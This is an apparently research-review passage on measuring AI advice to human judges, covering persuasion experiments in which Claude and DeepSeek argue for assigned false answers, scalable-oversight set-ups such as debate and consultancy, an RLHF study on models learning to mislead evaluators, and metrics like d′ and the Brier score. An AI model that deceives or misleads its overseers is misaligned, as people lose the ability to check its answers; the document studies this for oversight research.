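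In a follow-up, 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and 185 took it alone. The researchers replaced the forecasting questions with six on finance and twelve on conspiracy theories. Half of the theories were true, including that the CIA tested LSD on unwitting citizens. The table shows accuracy in both experiments, with the difference from the solo group in brackets. The last column averages the truthful and deceptive results.

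| Adviser | Solo group | Truthful persuasion | Deceptive persuasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) | 68.8% (−1.4) |
| Human persuaders | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) | 70.2% (0) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) | 70.7% (−4.6) |

Claude had more influence than the human persuaders in both directions, but its judges were no more accurate overall than people who worked alone. They were 1.4 points less accurate, a difference small enough to be chance. DeepSeek's judges were 4.6 points less accurate, which is probably not chance, judging by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations.

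Quiz takers gave no answer before the chat, so nobody can count their reversals directly, but the differences in accuracy from control give a minimum. Truthful persuasion by Claude must have turned at least 12 answers in 100 from wrong to right, and deceptive persuasion at least 15 in 100 from right to wrong. Claude changed an average of at least 13 or 14 answers in 100 across the two conditions, even though overall accuracy barely changed.

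The choice of questions also affects whether the average ends up above or below the solo score. People who are right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 points from truthful advice but can lose 70 from deceptive advice. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 12 easiest questions, which more than 90% of the solo group had answered correctly. The gain from truthful persuasion by Claude rose to 15.3 points and the loss from deceptive persuasion shrank to 10.9, so the average was about 2 points above the solo group instead of below it. Because the choice of questions can change the sign, I would not read much into a small net effect.

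The length of the quiz probably mattered too. When Claude argued for wrong answers, quiz takers followed its advice less often as the quiz went on, with the rate falling by about 1.6 percentage points per question. The rate for right answers showed no significant decline. Quiz takers may have learned from noticing when Claude was wrong. After staying at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

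The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, using only the trivia and illusion questions. DeepSeek got judges to accept wrong answers more often than the humans did (34.7% against 28.2%), but its lead on right answers could be due to chance. This comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments.

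### Following truthful advice and being wrong

When Claude gave truthful advice, judges followed it 88.6% of the time but were right only 82.4% of the time. The two rates should be equal, because following advice that argues for the right answer means choosing that answer.

The scoring rules in the paper's appendix explain most of this gap. For forecasting questions, the researchers gave persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks instead of an answer. They counted a judge as following truthful advice if the judge's answer matched that trend, but as accurate only if it matched what later happened. The trend did not hold for 4 of the 18 forecasting questions, so on those a judge could follow "truthful" advice and be wrong. These four questions account for roughly four of the six points if judges treated them like the other forecasting questions.

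The trivia and illusion questions don't have this problem. On these questions, judges were right 94% of the time when Claude was truthful, about 14 points above the solo group, and 60% of the time when it was deceptive, about 19 points below. The average is again slightly below solo accuracy, so the way the researchers scored the forecasts doesn't explain the lack of a net gain.

### High accuracy without any checking

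Judge accuracy is also a common measure in research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that it is the wrong measure. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the AI argues for whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so an OpenTrust judge would be right just as often. A weaker judge who tried to check the AI's work might well score lower. But OpenTrust provides no oversight, because the judge would believe the AI even if it lied.

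The invented advisers have the same problem. If A and B argued for the right answer 90% of the time instead of half the time, B's agreeable judges would be right 76% of the time, while A's discerning judges would still be right only 70% of the time.

Something similar happened in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In its first study, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer and then questioned GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four.

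Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards. But the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

But participants who always copied the model would have repeated all its errors. Participants ended on the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. Going by their overall accuracy, they must also have rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, so they lost more right answers than they gained. Not all 72 successes came from good questioning. In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, despite having got it wrong earlier. The researchers credited 40 to participants who had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information.

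A stricter test is whether a person with an AI does better than either alone, but passing it doesn't prove that the person can check the AI's work. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people with an AI assistant passed this test. On its factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the AI were less likely to be right. A plausible explanation is that successful participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. This strategy works only as long as people know things the AI doesn't.

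AI judges can be just as trusting. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let a strong model choose which answer to defend to a weaker model acting as judge. The judge was equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong, so its accuracy depended mostly on how often the strong model chose the right answer.

When the adviser's answers are randomly assigned and half of them are wrong, a judge who believes everything scores only 50%, so blind trust gives no advantage. The OpenTrust objection is therefore only a minor problem for the quiz experiment. It does mean that researchers cannot validly compare raw accuracy between a study that assigns the adviser's answers and one that lets the adviser choose.

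### Weak baselines

Assigning wrong answers half the time also causes a problem when researchers use consultancy as the baseline for another method. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that several experiments have found judges less accurate under this kind of consultancy than under debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider it a weak baseline. A consultancy judge hears only the wrong side in half the cases, while a debate judge always hears both, so the result mostly confirms that hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues concede the same about their own experiments.

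A judge working alone is often a weak baseline as well. In some experiments, the adviser can read a passage that the judge cannot see, so almost any contact with the adviser gives the judge new information. Higher accuracy than the solo judge's therefore doesn't show that one way of arranging the conversation is better than another. The solo group in the quiz experiment had a smaller disadvantage. Its members could move on after 20 seconds, while people with a partner had to spend at least two minutes on each question. Extra time to think might explain part of the gain under truthful persuasion, but it probably doesn't explain the loss under deceptive persuasion.

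Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues would replace judge accuracy with a measure of how much better an adviser does when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. I think accuracy is still worth reporting, because people who rely on an adviser care about being right. But experiments should report it separately for cases where the adviser was right and cases where it was wrong. When the adviser chooses its own answers, the baselines should include the score a judge would get by always copying the adviser.

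### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Judges who check an AI's work can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and overall accuracy counts both errors equally. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported wrong acceptances separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve of, makes the model's mistakes harder to spot.

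Their evaluators judged outputs from a model before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For reading-comprehension questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer against a long passage. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with rewards based on human judgments of similar answers and the other on general chatbot ratings.

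| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate is 100% minus judge accuracy. In the second row, it rose by only 7 points while acceptance of wrong answers rose by more than 23, probably because evaluators became more willing to accept answers in general and so also rejected fewer right ones. Reporting only accuracy would have made the change look much smaller. The models barely improved at either task.

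Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious problems in the training code of the study, which researchers had cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The code cut the reading passages so short that in about 86–88% of examples the model could not have worked out the right answer. The system that assigned rewards was never given the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. In the programming task, the code also cut short about a third of the problems.

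Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had hardly changed. Wen's team told them that it had deliberately limited the information to imitate evaluators who cannot check everything, but the paper does not mention this.

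The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two rows. The evaluators did accept more wrong outputs from the trained models, so the study is still a good example of an effect that overall accuracy can understate. The study is much weaker evidence about RLHF, because a model that cannot find the right answer can learn little except how to sound convincing.

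## Truth discernment and readiness to agree

In the RLHF study, evaluators accepted many more wrong outputs after the training, but much of this change did not show up in overall accuracy. *Truth discernment* is the share of true items that people accept minus the share of false items they accept. Someone who believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 40 percentage points, while someone who believes everything or nothing scores zero.

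In an experiment with an adviser, the items are the positions the adviser argues for. If *H* is the follow rate when the adviser is right and *F* is the follow rate when it is wrong, discernment is *H* − *F*. When every question has two options and the adviser is right half the time, overall accuracy is (*H* + 100 − *F*)/2, in percent. An accuracy of 70% then always means a discernment of 40 points, so discernment gives no information beyond overall accuracy. But researchers have to record both rates to calculate discernment, and unlike accuracy, it does not automatically change with the share of true items.

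### Why a test needs true and false items

Truth discernment comes from research on misinformation, where many studies have shown people only false headlines and counted a treatment as a success if belief in them fell. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, object that a treatment that makes people doubt everything would pass this test. Such a treatment could do more harm than good, because true news is far more common than false news. Suppose a warning lowers belief in all headlines by 10 percentage points. Someone who reads 95 true headlines and 5 false ones will, on average, reject 9.5 more true headlines and 0.5 more false ones.

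If the AI adviser in an experiment always argues for the truth, researchers can't tell whether judges weighed its evidence or would have agreed with anything it argued.

Guay and colleagues recommend using discernment as the main outcome, then analyzing belief in true and false items separately. The separate analysis matters because a treatment that raises belief in everything can have the same effect on discernment as one that lowers belief in everything. They also point out that subtracting the rate of belief in false items from the rate for true items treats believing a false item as being as bad as believing a true one is good. Researchers who disagree should choose other weights and state them before collecting data.

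### ChatGPT as a fact-checker

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, used discernment to test whether AI fact-checks help people. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political headlines. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. One group always saw ChatGPT's assessment as well, another could click to see it, and another saw a fact-check by a human.

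ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. It labeled only three of the 20 true headlines as true, labeled four as false, and was unsure about 13. Testing it only on false headlines would have made it look like an excellent fact-checker.

The table shows how discernment differed from the control group, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

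| Fact-checks | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 (−10.0 to 0.9) | −0.4 (−3.9 to 3.1) |
| ChatGPT, optional | −0.3 (−5.5 to 5.0) | −0.7 (−4.2 to 2.9) |
| Human | +18.1 (12.0 to 24.0) | +9.0 (4.9 to 13.3) |

Despite the paper's title, the overall drop of 4.5 points could be due to chance. The evidence of harm is clearer for particular headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1. Weighted by the number of headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts on false headlines did little to offset them.

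The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which rose 15.6 points. Belief in false headlines hardly changed, so the fact-checks would have looked nearly useless in a study with only false headlines.

The human and ChatGPT fact-checks differed in more than their source, so the comparison doesn't show that people trust humans more than AI. The human fact-checks opened with a plain, correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT was often unsure and sometimes wrong. DeVerna and colleagues also added the human condition a year later, with new participants. DeVerna told PsyPost, in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that the version of ChatGPT in the study was already outdated and that others might give different results.

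When the fact-checks were optional, people who looked at them were 29 points more likely to believe headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. This probably reflects who chose to look. Some may have wanted confirmation of a headline they already believed, and then ignored the answer.

### Signal detection theory

Discernment is a single number, so it can't show whether people have also become more willing to accept items in general. Signal detection theory provides a separate number for that. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. An operator can catch more planes by getting better at telling them from static, or by reporting more blips as planes, which also produces more false alarms.

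A judge who listens to an adviser is in a similar position. Suppose that each time the adviser makes its case, the judge forms an impression of how convincing the case is. The impression varies from question to question, but a judge with some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones will find the adviser more convincing, on average, when it is right. The judge agrees whenever the impression exceeds a certain threshold.

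The simplest version of the theory assumes that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for cases where the adviser is right and one for cases where it is wrong. *H* is the share of the first curve that lies above the bar, and *F* is the share of the second. To work back from these rates to the curves, researchers convert each rate to a normal score, *z*. This is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve at which that share of the curve lies below. A rate of 50% has a *z* of 0, 84% has a *z* of about 1, and 16% about −1. Then

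*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

*Sensitivity*, or *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 if the judge can't tell right advice from wrong. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the curves. At the midpoint, *c* is 0 and the judge rejects right advice as often as they accept wrong advice. A negative *c* means the bar is below the midpoint, so the judge agrees more often whether or not the adviser is right. This report describes a more negative *c* as a greater *readiness to agree*.

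Judges advised by B, the invented adviser that makes them more ready to agree, have an *H* of 80% and an *F* of 60%. The corresponding normal scores are 0.84 and 0.25, so *d′* is 0.59 and *c* is −0.55. Without an adviser, *H* is 60% and *F* is 40%, so *d′* is 0.51 and *c* is 0. B therefore changes *c* much more than *d′*.

The formulas don't work for a judge who always agrees, because the normal score of 100% is infinite. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues describe a common correction in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, which replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of items. A judge who follows the adviser on five out of five questions then gets a rate of 90%. With so few questions, the correction changes the result substantially.

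Batailler and colleagues also show why it helps to separate the two numbers. They reanalysed studies that had asked whether people believe fake news because they don't think hard enough or because it suits their politics. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking had a higher *d′*. People also set a lower bar (*c*) for headlines that suited their political side, and reflective thinkers did so as much as others. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat this preference for congenial claims as a separate factor from a person's general tendency to call things true. A judge's average *c* could likewise combine a low bar for advice they like with a high bar for advice they don't.

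A change in *c* does not show what caused it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, warn that people's threshold for calling an item true may have stayed the same while all the items came to seem more true, or all less true. An adviser could therefore lower *c* by winning the judge's trust, or by making every position sound stronger, whether right or wrong. In both cases, "readiness to agree" describes the pattern of answers, not necessarily a trait of the judge.

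Researchers also differ in which cases they count. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Under this rule, B's judges accept right advice 50% of the time (20 of the 40 in every 100 who start out wrong) and wrong advice 33% of the time (20 of the 60 who start out right). This gives a *d′* of 0.43 and a *c* of +0.22, which looks like reluctance to agree. Most people who disagree with an adviser keep their own answer, so the same judges can have a positive *c* under this rule and a negative *c* when all cases are counted.

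### The quiz experiment rescored

In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, and signal detection theory can show how much of that difference came from participants' readiness to agree. The table gives two sets of scores, one calculated from the published follow rates and the other from the published accuracy figures. The last row describes someone who ignores the adviser. Their answers match right advice as often as they are right on their own, and match wrong advice as often as they are wrong, so *c* is 0.

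| | *H* | *F* | Discernment | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, from follow rates | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 points | 1.31 | −0.55 |
| Human persuaders, from follow rates | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 points | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Claude, from accuracy | 82.4% | 44.9% | 37.5 points | 1.06 | −0.40 |
| Human persuaders, from accuracy | 78.0% | 37.6% | 40.4 points | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Ignoring the adviser (solo accuracy) | 70.2% | 29.8% | 40.4 points | 1.06 | 0 |

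By either method, Claude's judges were no better than the human persuaders' judges at telling right advice from wrong, but they were more ready to agree. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that chance could explain the gap in *d′* but not the gap in *c*. Claude's extra persuasiveness therefore shows up almost entirely as readiness to agree. Claude's *c* of −0.55 happens to match adviser B's.

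The accuracy rows give a fairer comparison with people who worked alone, because the follow rates measure how often forecasts matched the recent trend, not the outcome. The *d′* calculated from accuracy is about the same in all three groups.

DeepSeek shows the same pattern on the trivia and illusion questions. Its follow rates of 91.9% and 34.7% give a *d′* of 1.79 and a *c* of −0.50, compared with 1.84 and −0.35 for the humans.

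All these scores come from pooled rates, and pooling can make judges look less discerning than they are. For example, if two judges each have a *d′* of 1.5, but one has a very low bar for agreeing (*c* = −1) and the other a very high one (*c* = +1), their average hit and false-alarm rates are 68% and 32%, which give a *d′* of only 0.94. Pooling may have affected Claude's score more than the humans', because Claude's judges varied more in how often they followed wrong advice. A better analysis would estimate *d′* and *c* for each judge, using a statistical model that accounts for the small number of questions.

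Claude's style may be one reason for the lower *c*. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of absolute certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than the human persuaders did, and that judges more often followed persuaders who used them. When the researchers tested five features of the text together, only this one explained a significant part of Claude's lead. Such words could make right and wrong answers sound equally certain. But the researchers did not assign persuaders to use them, and DeepSeek used them even more than Claude while being less persuasive overall.

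### What an adviser gains by arguing for the truth

The measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues would use in place of judge accuracy is called the *agent score difference*. It is

ln *p*ₜ − ln *p*ₓ

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after an adviser has argued for it, and *p*ₓ is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after an adviser has argued for that. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If the difference is positive, an adviser trained to be believed has a reason to argue for the truth. If it is zero, falsehoods work just as well. A judge who believes everything, as in OpenTrust, gives a difference of zero however often the adviser happens to be right.

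In the worked example, a judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, for a difference of 0.29. Adviser B's follow rates are also 0.8 and 0.6.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure in a small benchmark with AI models in every role. The questions were 100 grade-school maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. Versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek v3 acted as advisers, some with a calculator, and the weaker GPT-4o mini was the judge. To compute the results, the researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors, because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite. Their formula then simplifies to 2 × (*p*ₜ − *p*ₓ), so the score is twice the gap between the judge's belief after hearing a truthful adviser and after hearing a lying one.

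| Set-up | Agent score difference (squared-error version) | Gap in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

The scores for the judge alone measure how much an adviser would gain by simply endorsing what the judge already believed. Debate did slightly better than this baseline, and consultancy did far worse. More persuasive advisers widened the gap under debate but not under consultancy.

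The researchers conclude that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions did much less damage. This is plausible, but the consultants, unlike the other advisers, were also told that convincing the judge was their only goal. Because the only judge was a fairly weak model, the benchmark is better evidence that the measure can reveal large differences than that people would respond the same way.

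### Why the measures disagree about adviser B

The table shows the scores for the invented advisers. The agent score difference is in its logarithmic form and treats follow rates as beliefs.

| Measure | No adviser | A (discerning) | B (agreeable) | C (certain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 20 points | 40 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| *d′* | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | −0.55 | 0 |
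| Agent score difference | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

A scores highest on discernment, *d′* and the agent score difference, while C's scores are the same as with no adviser. With B, discernment stays at 20 points, *d′* rises slightly and the agent score difference falls.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how *H* and *F* change when people become readier to agree and nothing else changes. Discernment stays the same if *H* and *F* rise by the same number of points, as they do in B. The agent score difference stays the same only if they rise by the same proportion, but in B *F* rises by a half and *H* by only a third. In signal detection theory, lowering the threshold for agreeing raises both rates by the same amount in normal scores. Lowering it enough to take *H* from 60% to 80% would take *F* from 40% to 63%. B's judges accept wrong advice only 60% of the time, so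 under this theory they are slightly more discerning.

The gap between discernment and *d′* can be much larger. If the same judges became more willing to agree and accepted 95% of right advice, they would also accept 87% of wrong advice. Discernment would fall from 20 points to 8, but *d′* would not change.

The two measures can also disagree on real data. On the trivia and illusion questions in the quiz experiment, Claude's judges followed right advice 94% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time, while people working alone were right about 80% of the time. Discernment was lower with Claude (54 points, compared with about 60), but *d′* was a little higher (about 1.8, compared with 1.7). Discernment is more useful for estimating how many wrong answers people end up with, while *d′* is a better guide to their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, if the bell curves are a reasonable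 model. Both are calculated from *H* and *F*, so researchers should publish those rates whichever measure they use.

### Ratings on a scale

The dispute is sharper when people give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. Guay and colleagues define discernment as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, reply that this score also depends on how people use the rating scale. For example, when Higham moved from Canada to the UK to teach, he lowered his average essay mark from about 70% to about 62% to match local custom, without changing his opinion of any essay.

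To show the size of the problem, Higham and colleagues modelled people who rate headlines from 1 to 7 and whose ability to tell true from fake is fixed at a *d′* of 1. If they use the whole scale, the difference between their average ratings of true and fake headlines is 0.997. It rises to 1.184 if they become stricter, and to 2.180 if they mostly answer 1 or 7.

Adviser C has the same effect. Without an adviser, judges on average rate the assigned position 52% likely when it is right and 48% likely when it is wrong, a difference of 4 points. C pushes everyone's confidence to 90%, so the averages become 58% and 42%, a difference of 16 points. A's judges have the same averages. A difference in average ratings therefore doesn't distinguish an adviser that improves judgment from one that only makes people surer.

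The agent score difference also has this weakness when researchers calculate it from each judge's stated probability instead of follow rates. Averaging the logarithms over judges gives 0.08 without an adviser, 0.34 for A and 0.44 for C, so C now scores best.

Higham and colleagues recommend the *area under the ROC curve* instead. Researchers use each point on the scale in turn as the threshold for accepting an item, plot *H* against *F* for each threshold, and measure the area under the line joining the plotted points. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the ratings, so C's area stays at 0.60, as with no adviser, while A's rises to 0.70. In the model of headline ratings, the area varied by only 0.019 across the three ways of using the scale.

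This solution needs ratings, because yes-or-no answers provide only one bar. With one bar, the area under the straight lines is (1 + *H* − *F*)/2, with the rates written as fractions, and this area would rank advisers exactly as discernment does.

The choice of measure has changed conclusions about a popular treatment. In the online game *Bad News*, players produce fake news, which is meant to help them recognise the tricks later. An earlier experiment found that after the game, players gave lower ratings to both true and fake news, but especially to fake news, which looked like better discernment. Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found almost the same area under the curve before and after the game (0.82 and 0.83), along with a clear shift toward calling everything fake. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reached a similar conclusion from five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a related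 game, *Go Viral!*.

Researchers who favour these treatments have since reached the opposite conclusion, also using signal detection theory. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos of this kind made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general.

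Stafford finds the new analysis persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, and an independent study found more scepticism without better discernment. If the group's fake headlines share obvious signs of being false, participants could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. Neither *d′* nor the area under the curve would detect this, because both measure only how well people separate the items they were shown.

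## Calibration and the Brier score

The area under the ROC curve is the same for a judge who is 60% sure of every answer and one who gives the same answers but is 90% sure. To tell these judges apart, researchers have to measure *calibration*, which is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often they are right. A judge is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

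Researchers usually check this with a *calibration curve*. They sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and plot the share of correct answers in each band against that confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The method is older than research on AI. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed.

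| Forecast chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

It rained more often when the forecast chance of rain was higher, so the forecasts contained information. But the forecast chances were too high. When the forecaster gave at least an 80% chance of rain, it rained only half the time.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. If half the claims in a test are true, a judge who gives every claim a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell true claims from false ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore say forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. For a yes-or-no question, sharp means close to 0% or 100%.

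### Why honest probabilities get the best score

The *Brier score* takes both qualities into account. For each case, let *p* be the stated probability of an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all cases. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Always saying 50% gives exactly 0.25, whatever happens. (Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores are twice as large.)

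For the invented advisers, *p* is the judge's confidence in their own answer and *o* is 1 if that answer is right. Judges advised by C, which only adds certainty, are 90% confident but right 60% of the time. They score 0.01 on each right answer and 0.81 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.33. The average score is 0.24 with no adviser, 0.21 with A, which makes judges more discerning, and 0.24 with B, which makes them more agreeable. The Brier score reflects C's effect, which accuracy and discernment do not, but it is the same with B as with no adviser.

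Suppose a judge privately believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The judge can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A judge who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 50% or 90%, and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if reporting one's real belief gives a better expected score than reporting anything else.

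Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. Averaging the gap between *p* and *o* without squaring it would reward exaggeration, because the same judge would expect a score of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and a better score, 0.30, for saying 100%. Under the squared version, Brier wrote, a forecaster who tries to beat the system by forecasting only zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself" unless his skill justifies such certainty.

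### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A poor Brier score can come from badly chosen numbers, from a lack of information or from hard questions. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated these causes. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Group the forecasts by their stated probability. Let *P*ₖ be the probability stated in group *k*, *w*ₖ the group's share of all forecasts, *f*ₖ the share of cases in the group where the event happened, and *f* the share over all cases. Then

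Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *P*ₖ)²

resolution = Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)²

uncertainty = *f*(1 − *f*)

*Reliability* measures the distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, so a high value is bad, despite the term's name. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is not, so a high value is good. *Uncertainty* depends only on how common the event is.

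To apply this to the invented advisers, suppose the questions are claims, half of them true, and the Brier score uses the probability each judge gives that a claim is true. A judge who is 60% confident that a claim is false gives it a 40% chance of being true. This conversion doesn't change the Brier score.

| | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
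|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| A (discerning) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| B (agreeable) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| C (certain) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A improves the score through resolution. Claims A's judges consider likely are true 70% of the time instead of 60%, which is further from the overall rate of 50%. C worsens the score through reliability, because claims its judges consider 90% likely are true only 60% of the time.

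The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can fix reliability but not resolution. An analyst who knew the record of C's judges could replace every 90% forecast with 60% and every 10% forecast with 40%, which would bring the score back to 0.24. Siegert shows that the reliability term equals the improvement in the score from this kind of correction. No relabelling could turn the forecasts of judges without an adviser into those of A's judges, because A's judges have information that the others lack.

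The split depends on which event researchers score. If they score whether the judge's own answer is right, instead of whether the claim is true, the totals stay the same but the "uncertainty" term becomes accuracy × (1 − accuracy). A's gain then appears as lower uncertainty, as if its judges had faced easier questions. A's resolution is zero because its judges state the same confidence every time. Researchers who report the split should therefore state which event they scored.

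Ratings on a 0–100 slider cause a smaller problem. Researchers have to group them into bands, and Siegert explains that if ratings vary within a band, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the original Brier score. Very narrow bands can also make the split misleading, because the share of right answers in each band is then based on only a few cases.

### Calibration when the adviser is right and when it is wrong

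B's judges are 60% confident whether B is right or wrong, but they are right 80% of the time when B is right and 40% of the time when B is wrong. They are therefore underconfident by 20 points when B is right and overconfident by 20 points when B is wrong. These errors cancel out in the average, so the judges appear perfectly calibrated, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy overall. Their Brier score is 0.20 when B is right and 0.28 when B is wrong.

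A's judges, by contrast, are right 70% of the time and 70% confident in both situations. A single calibration curve for B's judges would lie exactly on the diagonal even though they accept most of B's false claims, so researchers need to report calibration separately for cases where the adviser was right and cases where it was wrong.

### The COVID-19 debate study

Rahman and colleagues ran one of the few human experiments on AI advisers with Brier scores from before and after the conversation. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and half were skeptics, whom the researchers defined as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

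In each session, a judge assessed one claim, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. Each session was either a debate or a consultancy with a randomly assigned verdict. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every adviser and could cite a pool of accurate and misleading web sources, but judges had to rely on the arguments alone. Sessions had three rounds, let the judge ask questions, and lasted about 11 minutes on average. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind.

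| | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
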